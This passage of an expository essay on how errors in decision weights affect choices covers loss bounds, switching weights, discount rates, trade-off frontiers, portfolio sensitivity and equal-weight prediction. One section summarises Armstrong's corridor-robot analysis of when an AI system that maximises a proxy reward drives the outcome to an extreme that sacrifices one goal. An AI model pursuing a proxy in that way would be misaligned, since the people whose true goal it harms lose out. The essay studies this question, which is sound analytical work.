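loss ≤ |w₁ − v₁| R₁ + |w₂ − v₂| R₂ + …

In the railway yard example, both weights are off by 0.02 and both ranges are 10, so the loss is at most 0.4. The actual loss is 0.08, partly because A and B differ by only 2 blocks and 6 hectares. Using those differences in the formula instead of the full ranges lowers the limit to 0.16. The actual loss is 0.08 below that limit because A appears to beat B by 0.08 under the mistaken weights.

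The proof does not rely on straight edges or corners, so it also applies to a short menu of options that the council cannot combine, or to a frontier that curves inwards. In the city's original table of four plans, the analysts overrated each thousand appointments by 6 points, and the plans differed by up to 50 thousand appointments. The loss could therefore have been at most 300 points, and it was 100.

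Researchers in decision-focused learning, which trains prediction models to produce good decisions instead of accurate predictions, use versions of the same bound. In *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) multiply the average length of the error vector by twice the greatest distance of any option from zero. In *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026) multiply the largest possible length of the error vector by the greatest distance between two options. For the railway yard, these formulas give 0.57 and 0.4.

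All of these limits can be large even when the errors don't affect the choice. For example, doubling every weight makes each error as large as the true weight but leaves the choice unchanged. Rescaling the mistaken weights to match the true ones as closely as possible before applying the formula fixes this.

Elmachtoub and Grigas wanted to train models directly on the loss, but it is a poor guide for training because it jumps at a switching weight and is flat inside a band, where small adjustments to the model make no difference. They therefore train on an upper bound on the loss that changes continuously. Here, the bound uses a third set of weights, 2v − w, which differ from the true weights w in the same direction as v but by twice as much. The bound is the top score under these weights minus the score they give the truly best option. In the railway yard, the exaggerated weight on housing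 is 0.78, so A scores 7.80 and B scores 7.56, and the bound is 0.24.

In one set of route-planning simulations, the advantage of training a model on the decision loss, rather than for accurate prediction, grew as the model's form became less suited to the data. Hu and colleagues argue that ordinary prediction often does better. They simulated journeys across a grid with 40 roads of uncertain cost. When the model was flexible or had the correct form, fitting the costs as accurately as possible led to better routes than training on the decision loss. Training on the decision loss did better only when the model was linear and the true relationship was not. Someone with roughly the right picture of the values at stake may therefore do best by estimating the weights accurately.

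### The kink at a switching weight

The best attainable value, h, is the highest of the three lines in the table. Its slope is −10 where C is best, 2 where B is best and 10 where A is best. h has a kink at a weight of 3/4, where its slope jumps by 8, from 2 to 10.

Suppose the council believes the weight is just above 0.75 and chooses A. If the true weight is e below 0.75, the loss is 8e, as long as B is the best choice. The last column below gives the loss from the same error on a rounded frontier, where the council can choose any point on the quarter circle of radius 10 that passes through all three options.

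| True weight | Error | Loss with three corners | Loss on the quarter circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.026 |
| 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.001 |

The loss is first-order with corners and second-order on the circle.

Adding options along the circle makes the case with corners more like the circle itself. Suppose the council finds a fourth option, also on the circle, with 9.6 blocks and 2.8 hectares. This option is best for weights between 2/3 and 7/8, so confusing 0.74 with 0.76 no longer causes any loss. The single kink of 8 has become two, of 4.8 and 3.2. With many options along the circle, the council's choice changes more often as the weight varies, but each change is smaller and leads to a smaller loss.

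In a linear program, the best attainable value changes continuously with the weights, but the best choice can jump. In *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters*, Istace, Derval and colleagues (2026) give a two-variable example in which one quantity in the best solution is 3 until a parameter reaches −7, and can then drop to 0. They proved that the discontinuity disappears if the decision-maker accepts any solution within some tolerance of the best, however small the tolerance. The set of acceptable solutions then changes gradually, because it includes the next corner before that corner becomes the best.

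Energy planners call this jump penny switching, in which a tiny change in the cost of one technology makes a model replace it entirely with another. In *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, Neumann and Brown (2019) studied a fully renewable electricity system for Europe and found a large range of possible investments within 0.5% of the minimum cost. Planners can use that range to pick a system the public will accept. The range also means that a model's cheapest plan is weak evidence of which technologies are worth having.

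Large errors in a linear model can still be expensive. *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) models investments in an industrial energy system in Germany under several scenarios for energy and carbon prices. A plan that was optimal for one scenario could cost up to 30.9% more than the best plan for another. The plan with the smallest worst-case excess never cost more than 2.2% above the best plan for any scenario.

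The council can hedge in a similar way with the railway yard. If it knows only that the weight lies between 0.7 and 0.8, choosing either A or B risks a loss of 0.4. Developing half the yard under each option limits the loss to 0.2. This split is not better than both corners at any weight, but it is a sensible choice for a council that doubts its weights.

### Averages over many decisions

For a council that makes many decisions, the true weight will rarely be very close to a switching weight. Suppose the true weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the council always overestimates it by 0.02. Its choice is wrong only if the true weight is within 0.02 below 1/3 or 3/4, which happens about 4% of the time. The average loss from a wrong choice is 0.10, so the average loss over all decisions is 0.004. If the error falls to 0.01, wrong choices become half as common and the average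 loss from each one halves, so the average loss over all decisions falls to 0.001.

The average loss is therefore second-order, even though the loss in a single decision can be first-order. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues proved this for linear programs in general, if the true weights vary smoothly from one decision to the next. They tested the result on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, using two million random sets of weights for each shape. The average loss grew as the error to a power between 1.98 and 2.02, though the pattern weakened for larger errors.

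Their formula also shows that an error adds to the average loss when near-ties are common, the tied options are far apart, and the error favours one of them over the other. They applied the formula to a battery used to buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. Errors in the gap between peak and off-peak prices affected the buying and selling decisions more than errors that raised or lowered all prices together. Concentrating a fixed number of simulations on the errors that mattered reduced the average loss by 30.8% compared with splitting them evenly.

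The result depends on how often near-ties occur, which Hu and colleagues describe with a number α. The chance that the best corner beats the next best by less than some small gap is at most proportional to the gap raised to the power α. The average loss is then roughly proportional to the error raised to the power 1 + α. If near-ties are no more common than chance would suggest, α is 1 and the loss is second-order, but if nothing limits how common they are, α is 0 and only the first-order bound remains.

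For someone facing a single large decision, the same calculation gives the probability of a loss instead of an average loss. The council with the railway yard has a 96% chance of losing nothing and a 4% chance of losing about 0.10. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the size of the options.

### When one option outgrows the others

If all three options for the yard became a hundred times larger, the switching weights would not change. The loss from confusing 0.74 with 0.76 would rise from 0.08 to 8, but it would still be about 1% of the best value.

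Uneven growth is more dangerous. Suppose the true weight on housing is only 0.005, so that the park, option C, is worth 9.95 and is clearly the best choice. A new building method then raises option A from 10 blocks to 1,000, while B and C stay the same. Option A is now worth 5, so C is still better. But if the council believes the weight is 0.01, A scores 10 and C scores 9.9, so the council builds A and loses about half the attainable value.

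Before the new method, the same mistake would have caused no loss, because C was best for any weight below 1/3. With it, A is better than C at any weight above about 0.0099. The range bound rises from 0.1 to 5.05, slightly more than the actual loss of 4.95. A rough guess at a tiny weight can work well for years and then fail when someone finds a way to supply the attribute in enormous quantities.

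### A guarantee in percentages

The error in that example was half a percentage point, but it doubled the weight on housing. If every weight is within a modest percentage of the correct weight, the council will keep most of the attainable value, however large or uneven the options become.

Suppose that every attribute is a good thing, in an amount of zero or more, and that every mistaken weight is within a fraction e of the true one. Each term in an outcome's mistaken score is then between 1 − e and 1 + e times the true term. The terms are never negative, so the same limits apply to their sum. This gives a chain of three inequalities:

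(1 + e) V(x(v); w) ≥ V(x(v); v) ≥ V(x(w); v) ≥ (1 − e) V(x(w); w)

The middle one holds because x(v) comes top under the mistaken weights. Dividing both ends by 1 + e gives

V(x(v); w) ≥ (1 − e)/(1 + e) × V(x(w); w)

| Largest percentage error in any weight | Share of the best value kept, at least |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 5% | 90% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 33% |

For small errors, the largest possible loss is about twice the percentage error, so the guarantee is first-order. No better guarantee is possible without further assumptions. Suppose two attributes have equal true weights, and the council must choose between 11 units of the first and 9 units of the second. If it underrates the first attribute by 10% and overrates the second by 10%, both options score 9.9. Choosing the second then keeps 9/11 of the best value, which is the 82% in the table.

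The proof also covers errors of different sizes. The council keeps at least a fraction of the best value equal to the smallest ratio of mistaken to true weight divided by the largest. When option A grew to 1,000 blocks, the ratios were about 0.995 for green space and 2 for housing, so the council was guaranteed at least 49.7% of the best value, and it kept 50.3%. If it ignores an attribute entirely, the smallest ratio is zero and there is no guarantee.

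Like the range bound, the guarantee holds for any feasible set. It also holds with diminishing returns as long as no attribute's score is negative, so it does not apply to the logarithmic budget, where scores are negative.

### Subtracting bads from goods

The guarantee fails when outcomes contain bad things as well as good ones. Suppose that the council must choose between two industrial projects and that a unit of pollution is exactly as bad as a unit of income is good.

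| Project | Income | Pollution | True value | Value if the council underrates pollution by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 200 | 205 | −5 | 15.5 |
| Q | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9.1 |

With the mistaken weight, the council picks P. It loses 14, which is more than the best option is worth, so it ends up worse off than if it had built nothing. This can't happen when every attribute is good, even if the weights are wrong.

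P's true value is a small difference between two large numbers, so a 10% error in the weight on pollution changes P's score by 20.5, four times the size of its true value. If P were ten times larger, with 2,000 of income and 2,050 of pollution, the same error would cause a loss of 59. The percentage error no longer limits the loss as a share of the best value, but the range bound still applies. For P and Q at their original sizes, that bound is 0.1 × 204, or 20.4.

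Counting clean air as a good, instead of pollution as a harm, restores the guarantee, but the loss measured against doing nothing is as bad as before. If clean air is defined as 300 minus pollution, project P has 95 units of clean air and a total value of 295, while Q has 299 units and a total of 309. If the council underrates clean air by 10%, it still picks P and keeps 95% of the best value. The guarantee holds only because both totals now include 300 points that the council would have had anyway.

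A percentage of value therefore means little until someone specifies what counts as zero. The danger is greatest when an option does a great deal of both good and harm, because slightly misjudging the harm can then make a net loss look like a large gain.

### Errors in the discount rate

Most objectives that cover several years give later years less weight. The usual formula, which Schricker and colleagues apply to the costs in their energy model, gives year t a weight of 1/(1 + i)ᵗ, where i is the discount rate. Each year's benefits are then a separate attribute, and the discount rate sets all of the weights, so a small error in it compounds every year.

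Suppose the true rate is 2% and the council uses 3%. Economists often disagree by more than that.

| Years ahead | True weight | Weight used | Weight used as a share of the true weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 91% |
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 61% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.052 | 38% |
| 200 | 0.019 | 0.0027 | 14% |
| 500 | 0.00005 | 0.0000004 | 0.8% |

If the council wants the weight on benefits a century away to be within about 10% of its correct value, it has to set the discount rate to within a tenth of a percentage point of the correct rate. For benefits 500 years away, the margin is about a fiftieth of a point.

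A council must choose between road repairs worth £10 million today and a flood barrier that will prevent £100 million of damage in exactly 100 years. At the true discount rate of 2%, the barrier is worth £13.8 million today. At 3% it is worth £5.2 million, so a council using that rate repairs the roads and loses 28% of the attainable value. The two options are worth the same at a rate of about 2.33%.

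Steady benefits are less sensitive to the discount rate than distant ones, because much of their value comes from the first few decades. An income of £1 million a year forever is worth £50 million at 2% and £33 million at 3%, so the council would undervalue it by a third, compared with almost two-thirds for the flood barrier.

The error does most harm when waiting makes the options larger. Suppose the council has a fund that grows by 2.5% a year after inflation, and each pound does the same amount of good whenever the council spends it. At a true discount rate of 2%, the fund grows faster than the weights shrink, so the council should wait as long as it can. At 3%, the weights shrink faster, so the council should spend everything now. The best plan is always at one extreme or the other, and an error of one percentage point can reverse it.

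If the council can wait at most 100 years, spending now loses 39% of the attainable value. If it can wait 500 years, spending now loses 91%. A council that makes the opposite mistake, waiting 500 years because it believes the rate is 2% when the true rate is 3%, also loses 91%. As the horizon lengthens, the share lost approaches 100% in both cases, even though the error in the rate stays the same.

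## Flat and inward-curving trade-off frontiers

So far the loss has been second-order either because the values had diminishing returns, as in the council's logarithmic budget, or because the frontier was round, as on McClelland's quarter circle, where the values were linear. These are the same situation plotted on different axes.

Suppose the council again divides £10 million between clinics and parks, and the score of each service is the square root of the millions spent on it. On a graph of spending, the frontier is a straight line, because every extra pound for clinics is a pound less for parks, and all the curvature is in how value depends on spending. On a graph of scores, the same plans lie on a quarter circle, because the squares of the two scores always add up to 10. A split of £9 million and £1 million scores 3 and 1, for example, and an even split scores about 2.24 on each. The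 council's objective on this graph is a plain weighted sum of the scores. Changing the graph doesn't change which plan is best or how much value a given error in the weights loses.

So it makes little sense to ask whether a council's values are linear without also asking what it is measuring and what its options are. Once the axes show scores, the shape of the frontier determines how sensitive the choice is to the weights. The best point on a smooth frontier is where a straight line, with a slope set by the weights, just touches it. When the weights change, the slope changes and the best point moves, only a short way on a tightly curved frontier but a long way on a nearly straight one.

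If the frontier bends like a circle of radius R, turning the line through a small angle θ (in radians) moves the choice a distance Rθ along the frontier. When the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the loss is about ½Rθ². A flatter frontier has a larger R. The formula does not cover a perfectly straight frontier, which has no finite R.

### How far the best mix moves

Economists describe the same flatness with the elasticity of substitution, E. If the weight on clinics rises by 1% relative to the weight on parks, the best ratio of clinic spending to park spending rises by about E%. A convenient family of value functions keeps E constant:

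V = (w₁x₁^r + w₂x₂^r)^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/E

Here x₁ and x₂ are shares of the budget. E = 1 gives the logarithmic budget, E = 2 gives the square root, and the function approaches a linear one as E grows without limit. If each service gets half the budget, each scores (x^r) 0.71 when E is 2, 0.54 when E is 10 and 0.503 when E is 100. On a straight frontier each would score 0.5, so the frontier is almost straight at an elasticity of 100.

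The best shares, s₁ and s₂, are in the ratio (w₁/w₂)^E. Write δ for the error in the logarithm of the weight ratio. That error multiplies the ratio of the shares by e^(Eδ), which for small errors moves a fraction d = E·s₁·s₂·δ of the budget from one service to the other. Moving a fraction d away from the best split does as much harm as cutting the budget by d²/(2E·s₁·s₂). Putting the first expression into the second gives

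loss ≈ (E/2) · s₁ · s₂ · δ²

as a fraction of the budget. With the shares held fixed, making E ten times larger makes the loss ten times larger, because, as on a flatter hill, the longer move matters more than the gentler slope.

Suppose the true weights are 0.51 for clinics and 0.49 for parks, but the council swaps them. The logarithm of the clinics-to-parks weight ratio is then −0.04 when it should be 0.04, so δ is 0.08 in size.

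| Elasticity | Best share for clinics | Share the council gives clinics | Loss (share of budget) | Loss by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Linear | 1 | 0 | 3.9% | – |

At an elasticity of 100, the council moves 96% of its budget to the wrong service but loses less than 4% of the value it could have had. Making the values perfectly linear adds almost nothing to that loss, because the outcome has already reversed and the range bound limits the loss from that reversal.

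The formula is badly wrong in the third row because it assumes that s₁ and s₂ hardly change. At the true weights their product is only 0.018, which gives a loss of 0.57%, far too low. Halfway between the true and the mistaken weights, the shares are equal and their product is 0.25, which gives a loss of 8%, about twice the real one. The formula is reliable only when Eδ is well below 1, and in the table Eδ is 0.08, 0.8 and 8. Whether an error in the weights is small or large therefore depends on how it compares with 1/E, much as the temperature set the dividing line in Liu's analysis of language-model training.

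High elasticity also makes it hard to find a balanced plan by trial and error. Suppose E is 10 and the council tries nine evenly spaced weights on clinics, from 0.1 to 0.9. A weight of 0.5 gives an even split. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give splits of about 2 to 98 and 98 to 2, and the other six weights give even more extreme splits.

### When the frontier curves inwards

Some attributes interfere with each other. Suppose the council could restore its railway yard as a wetland for a rare bird that avoids buildings. The yard can hold ten blocks of housing or ten breeding pairs. If the council tries to fit in both, it has to leave a wide strip between the houses and the nests, so it gets only four blocks and four pairs.

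The compromise is on the frontier because no other plan has more of both. But with weights that add up to 1, it always scores 4, while the better of the two extremes scores at least 5, so no such weights make it the top-scoring plan.

On a graph, maximising a weighted sum means moving a straight line outwards and choosing the last feasible point it touches. If the frontier has a dent, the line passes the points inside it while still touching points on either side. A smooth dent may contain a point where the slope of the frontier matches the weights. On a frontier that curves outwards, that point would be the best plan, but in a dent it has a lower total than nearby plans on the frontier.

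Engineers often vary the weights to map out what they can achieve, but this method misses every design on an inward-curving part of the frontier. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) made this failure well known in engineering design.

A weighting error loses no more on an inward-curving frontier than on a straight one. If the true weights are 0.51 for housing and 0.49 for birds and the council swaps them, it gets the wetland, worth 4.9, instead of the housing, worth 5.1. That is a loss of 3.9%, the same as in the linear row of the table. The council would never choose anything between the extremes, so how far the frontier curves inward doesn't affect the loss. The curve does matter if the council wants to hedge with an even split. On a straight frontier, that would give five blocks and five pairs, worth 5 whatever the weights are,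 but on this one it is worth only 4.

A council with several sites can avoid the problem by building on half of them and flooding the other half. Where that is impossible, it can replace the sum with another scoring rule. Under one common rule, the council measures how far each attribute falls short of its best feasible level, multiplies each shortfall by the attribute's weight, and picks the plan whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The compromise falls short by 6 on both attributes, and each extreme falls short by 10 on one. At equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 3 for the compromise and 5 for each extreme, so the compromise wins. It also wins at any other weight on housing between 0.375 and 0.625.

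Rules like this one are the basis of decomposition methods, which turn a problem with many objectives into a set of single-objective problems whose solutions together approximate the frontier. Giagkiozis and Fleming (2015), in *Methods for Multi-Objective Optimization*, note that people often cite these methods as the answer to frontiers with dents, and examine the effects of using them instead of methods that compare designs directly on every objective.

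Which rule to use is a technical question when mapping a frontier, but a question of values when making the final decision. Under the shortfall rule, an extra block of housing is worth nothing unless housing is the attribute furthest behind, so the weights are no longer exchange rates. A council that is sure the half-and-half plan is best does not value blocks and breeding pairs at a fixed rate, and no weights will make a weighted sum rank that plan first.

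### A robot in a corridor

In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Stuart Armstrong used the shape of the frontier to ask when people should worry about AI systems that maximise a proxy. "Goodharting" means pursuing a proxy so hard that the result no longer serves the original goal.

In Armstrong's example, a robot lives in a corridor with left, centre and right squares. Its designer wants it to spend time either on the left or on the right, but the robot cannot find out which. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to left and 49.9% to right. To maximise its expected reward, it should go left and stay there forever. The probabilities act as weights, and shifting 0.2 percentage points from left to right would make the robot go right and stay there instead.

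Armstrong argues that this is not a failure. Suppose a designer wants the robot on the right but does not know which side it will favour. If both sides are equally likely, the designer should still prefer a robot that picks one end and stays there, because a robot that goes back and forth wastes time crossing the centre. A designer who already knows that the robot favours the left would object.

If the robot's behaviour is optimal, the fear of Goodharting must come from something the example leaves out. Armstrong suggests several possible sources. A learning process that penalises complexity may give too little probability to the true goal, since human goals are complicated. The true goal may also be harder to achieve than the alternatives, so that the robot puts its effort into the easy ones. And people's real preferences have diminishing returns, so in Armstrong's example, a universe with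 twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both.

To show the effect of diminishing returns, Armstrong lets the reward for each further turn on a square shrink very slowly, in proportion to 1/(log n + 1) after n turns there. As long as the robot gives both goals some probability and cares somewhat less about later turns than earlier ones, it will keep returning to both squares forever. But if the robot were 99% sure of left, the reward on the left would have to fall about a hundredfold before the right was worth a visit. With natural logarithms that takes more than 10⁴² turns, so curvature this weak offers no practical protection when the weights are lopsided.

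Armstrong then adds squares to the corridor. In one version, two compromise squares each give something to both goals. In another, two antagonistic squares each serve one goal very well and harm the other. The table shows the squares that lean left, and each has a mirror image that leans right.

| Square | Reward if left is the goal | Reward if right is the goal | Expected reward | Loss from swapping the probabilities |
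|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0.501 | 0.4% |
| Compromise | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.07% |
| Antagonistic | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.702 | 0.5% |

When the compromise squares are available, the robot settles on one and earns at least half a point a turn, whichever goal is right. With the antagonistic squares, it does best by harming the goal it considers slightly less likely.

Armstrong originally described the first version as positive-sum and the second as negative-sum. A reader pointed out in the comments on *When Goodharting is optimal* that this was backwards, because the rewards on an antagonistic square add up to 1.4 and those on a compromise square to only 1.2. The reader suggested that the trouble comes when one goal is served less well than if the robot had done nothing. Armstrong agreed that the wording was mistaken and corrected the post, which now explains the difference by the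 shape of the frontier. Small errors have small effects on a rounded frontier but are likely to push the outcome to one end of a flat one.

The reader then restated the point in terms of beliefs. On a rounded frontier, the robot goes to an extreme only if it is very confident, while on a straight or inward-curving one a moderate belief is enough. Real frontiers probably have stretches of both kinds. The robot would then jump across the inward-curving stretches, but the rounded ones would usually keep it from devoting itself to a single goal.

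The corrected account also explains why antagonism matters. If all of Armstrong's squares were in one corridor and walking took no time, a robot that divided its time equally between the two antagonistic squares would earn 0.7 for each goal. The compromise squares, at 0.7 and 0.5, would then lie where the frontier curves inward, and no probabilities would lead the robot to choose them. Another worry in the comments was that limited resources would be enough to set goals against each other. Armstrong replied that most of the economy deals with limited resources to everyone's benefit. On this view, the real problem is inherently opposed preferences, such as the wish to create as many flourishing lives as possible and negative utilitarianism, which counts only the reduction of suffering.

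Armstrong's argument has two limits. The small errors he describes have large effects on where the robot ends up, but swapping the probabilities lowers expected reward by at most half a percent in any of the three corridors. The AI researcher Rohin Shah also pointed out that the robot can't learn. If it could gather evidence about its goal, doing so would almost always be better than acting on its first guess, and Armstrong agreed.

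### Half the portfolio for almost nothing

Investors have known about this kind of jump for decades. In the standard theory, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, an investor chooses how much of each asset to hold to maximise the expected return minus a penalty for risk. The expected returns are the weights, and the amounts held are the attributes. The risk penalty creates the curvature, because spreading money over assets that rise and fall at different times reduces the total risk. An investor who misjudges an expected return has made a weighting error.

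An investor splits money between two funds that hold nearly the same shares. Both have the same expected return and a volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The investor scores each split by its expected return minus one and a half times its variance. The best split is half in each, but it reduces risk only slightly because the funds move together. If the investor wrongly believes that one fund will return a tenth of a percentage point more than the other, the split that looks best puts another 42% of the money into that fund. The loss in risk-adjusted return is about £2 a year on £10,000. If the correlation were 0.5, the same mistake would move less than 1% of the money and lose about 4p.

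Best and Grauer (1991), in *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*, found the same pattern in larger portfolios. When negative holdings were not allowed, a surprisingly small rise in the expected return of one asset drove half the securities out of the best portfolio, but the portfolio's expected return and risk hardly changed.

Their result depends on that restriction. Best and Grauer show that if investors can sell assets they do not own, and so hold negative amounts, the portfolio's return and risk can also be extremely sensitive. Without the restriction, nothing limits the range of each holding, so the range bound does not limit the loss.

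The sensitivity comes from combinations of assets that carry almost no risk, such as buying one of two similar funds and selling the other. There is hardly any curvature along such a combination, which corresponds to a very small eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. According to Palczewski and Palczewski (2014), in *Theoretical and empirical estimates of mean-variance portfolio sensitivity*, Best and Grauer traced the instability to the smallest eigenvalue and to the ratio of the largest to the smallest. Palczewski and Palczewski find that all the eigenvalues and the expected returns matter when investors estimate everything from past data.

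*Sensitivity Analysis for Mean-Variance Portfolio Problems*, a companion paper by Best and Grauer, shows that the best holdings are piecewise linear in the expected returns, so they change continuously rather than jump, though sometimes very steeply. *Fragility of Minimum-Variance Portfolios* (Ovalle, Laird and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example for an investor who cares only about risk. Two assets have volatilities of 0.99 and 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and the least risky portfolio holds only the first. If the ratio of the volatilities rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the paper's formula moves all the money to the second.

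In a simulation, Ovalle and colleagues had an investor estimate these risks from the latest 63 days of returns and adjust the portfolio daily for 250 days. The investor kept switching between the two assets, with an average turnover of about 14% a day, and the portfolio was persistently riskier than it needed to be. The extra risk can't have been large, though, because even putting everything in the wrong asset raises the variance by only 2%. Trading costs, which the variance leaves out, could easily do more damage than the extra risk.

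Bengtsson (2003), in *The Impact of Estimation Error on Portfolio Selection*, tested such errors in more realistic portfolios, using monthly returns on 30 large American companies. Bengtsson treated the averages and covariances of these returns as the true values, then added random errors 10,000 times. With errors of up to about 20% in the expected returns and no negative holdings, the average loss was at most 0.1% of the portfolio's cash-equivalent value, the certain sum an investor would accept in its place. Larger, more realistic errors increased the loss.

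That 0.1% is a share of the investor's wealth at the end of the period, including the money the investor started with. If the period is one month, as seems likely from the data, the same loss every month would add up to about 1.2% a year, which is a substantial part of what most investors hope to earn. Here too, a small percentage of the total can be a large percentage of the part the decision affects.

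One remedy is to add curvature. Many investors include a penalty on the sum of the squared holdings, which favours an even spread, or cap the share of any one asset. *From Efficient Frontier to Fragile Frontier* (Pellegrino, Vannucci and Siciliano, 2026) tested both with eight exchange-traded funds, varying the penalty, the cap and the errors in the estimates together and computing about 3,000 portfolios for each target return. When the target was low, the results depended mostly on the strength of the penalty. As it rose, the portfolios became less diversified and more variable, and the cap and the errors in expected returns came to matter more. To reach a high target, the investor has to rely on the few assets with high returns, so there are fewer ways to spread the money. A drawback of adding curvature is that the investor must decide how strong to make it, and at low targets that decision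 changed the portfolio more than the errors did.

### Who bears the jump

Replacing half the assets in a portfolio doesn't matter to an investor who cares only about the total, and it doesn't harm the assets that are sold. But when a city changes its spending, some families can lose a lot even if the total barely falls. Suppose 510 families care only about clinics and 490 care only about parks, each family has the same amount at stake, and the objective is linear. With the right weights, the council spends everything on clinics. With the weights swapped, it spends everything on parks. The total falls from 510 to 490, which is the 3.9% loss in the last row of the elasticity table, but the 510 families lose everything they cared about.

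The elasticity determines how strongly the council's spending responds to the swap. With the logarithmic budget, the swap cuts spending on clinics by 4%. At an elasticity of 10 it cuts it by a third, and at 100 by 98%. The village that used only the city's parks lost roughly in proportion to the error, but on a flat frontier, people who depend on a single service can lose all of it because of an error too small for anyone to notice.

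Whether this makes the mistake serious depends on whether one group's gain can make up for another's loss. In a weighted total it can, almost completely, because the 490 families who wanted parks now get everything they wanted instead of nothing. But the clinic families don't benefit from that unless somebody compensates them. Anyone who thinks the clinic families' loss should count for more than an equal gain to others is rejecting the linear total itself, and better weights would not resolve that objection.

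The losses also don't even out when the council makes many decisions. If it always gives clinics slightly too little weight, every near-tie that it gets wrong goes against the same families. Armstrong's defence of the robot relies on people not knowing which side the error will favour. Families who have watched the last ten decisions go to parks know which side it favours, so they have no reason to accept the policy as a fair gamble. If the attributes are antagonistic, these families may end up with negative value, like the designer whose robot settles on a square worth −0.1.

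On a straight frontier, protecting the losing side sacrifices little value. If the council divides the budget equally between clinics and parks, every family gets half of what it wants, and the total is 500 instead of 510, a loss of 2%. On a rounded frontier, the council would choose a mixture anyway when the weights are this close. The loss is larger for the yard with the birds, where the compromise is worth 4 and the better extreme is worth 5.1. If the council makes sure there that neither side ends up with nothing, it loses 22% of the attainable value.

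## How well rough weights have done in practical decisions

In the 1970s, several American psychologists argued that measuring weights precisely was mostly a waste of effort. Their evidence came from predictions such as which university applicants would do well, or which hospital patients were psychotic rather than neurotic. Such predictions are often made from a weighted total of each person's scores on several measures. A statistician can work out which weights would have predicted past cases best, but the psychologists found that equal weights often did about as well.

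*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports comparisons that Dawes and Corrigan published in 1974. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome for three of them, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is a useless one.

| Method | Grades at Illinois | Faculty ratings at Oregon | Psychiatric diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
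| Random weights | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Fitted weights, tested on new cases | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Fitted weights, tested on the same cases | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Dawes and Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each problem, fixing only whether each measure counted for or against. Even these weights did better than the judges. Equal weights also beat fitted weights on new cases in both university studies, because fitted weights partly reflect accidents of the sample. Fitted weights were clearly better for the diagnoses, where they could be based on 861 patients.

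Mathematical results also support using rough weights. In 1938, the statistician Wilks proved that when there are many positively correlated measures, almost any weights give nearly the same predictions. In 1975, Einhorn and Hogarth calculated how low the correlation between equally weighted scores and scores with fitted weights could fall, and found that it stays high in most applications.

When two measures are uncorrelated and equally spread out, the correlation between two weighted totals is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. If the true weights are in the ratio of three to one, a total with equal weights correlates 0.89 with the true total. At five to one, the correlation is still 0.83, and it can't fall below about 0.71 as long as both measures count in the right direction.

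Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, showed that the loss in this kind of prediction is second-order. With a single standardised measure, the share of variance lost is the square of the error in its coefficient, so if the correct coefficient is 0.9, any value from 0.8 to 1 loses at most 1% of the variance. For k uncorrelated measures whose true coefficients are equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, Wainer calculated that using 0.5 for all of them would lose less than k/96 of the variance on average.

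Wainer's estimate of a 2% loss for two measures is too low. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, mention that Laughlin had found errors in it. The average square of an error spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25 is 1/48, so the loss for k measures should be k/48, or about 4% for two. Stillwell and Edwards still thought Wainer's conclusion about prediction was sound, but they objected to applying it to decisions.

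### Why choosing is different from predicting

McClelland made this objection in detail in 1978. Someone predicting grades has to score every student, but someone choosing one option can ignore any that is dominated, meaning that another option is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The remaining options form the trade-off frontier, where more of one attribute means less of another. Commuters, for example, usually have to pay more for a faster journey. So the attributes are negatively correlated among the options worth considering, even if they are positively correlated among all the options.

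If two equally spread attributes have a correlation of r and their true weights are w and 1 − w, the share of the variance in true value that equal weights explain is

½(1 + r) / (1 − 2(1 − r)w(1 − w))

With true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, this is 80% when r is zero, which is the square of the 0.89 above. As r approaches −1, the percentage approaches zero, because the two attributes cancel out in the equally weighted total, which then hardly varies from one option to the next.

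To find realistic values of r, McClelland used a family of frontiers with the equation

xᵃ + yᵃ = 1

Each attribute is scored from 0 for the worst available level to 1 for the best. The frontier is a straight line when a is 1 and a quarter circle when a is 2. When a is 8, it is close to a square corner, and one option scores 0.92 on both attributes, so the decision is easy. McClelland simulated 5,000 options spread along each frontier and found correlations between the attributes of about −0.93 on the quarter circle and −0.73 when a is 8. Data on real choices gave similar correlations, such as −0.87 between quality and low cost among eight undominated cars.

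On the quarter circle, equal weights explain only 12.4% of the variance when the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. McClelland called using equal weights in such a case "a serious mistake". But the loss in value is only about 10%, as in McClelland's example above. The next table compares the two measures for the same true weights on three frontiers.

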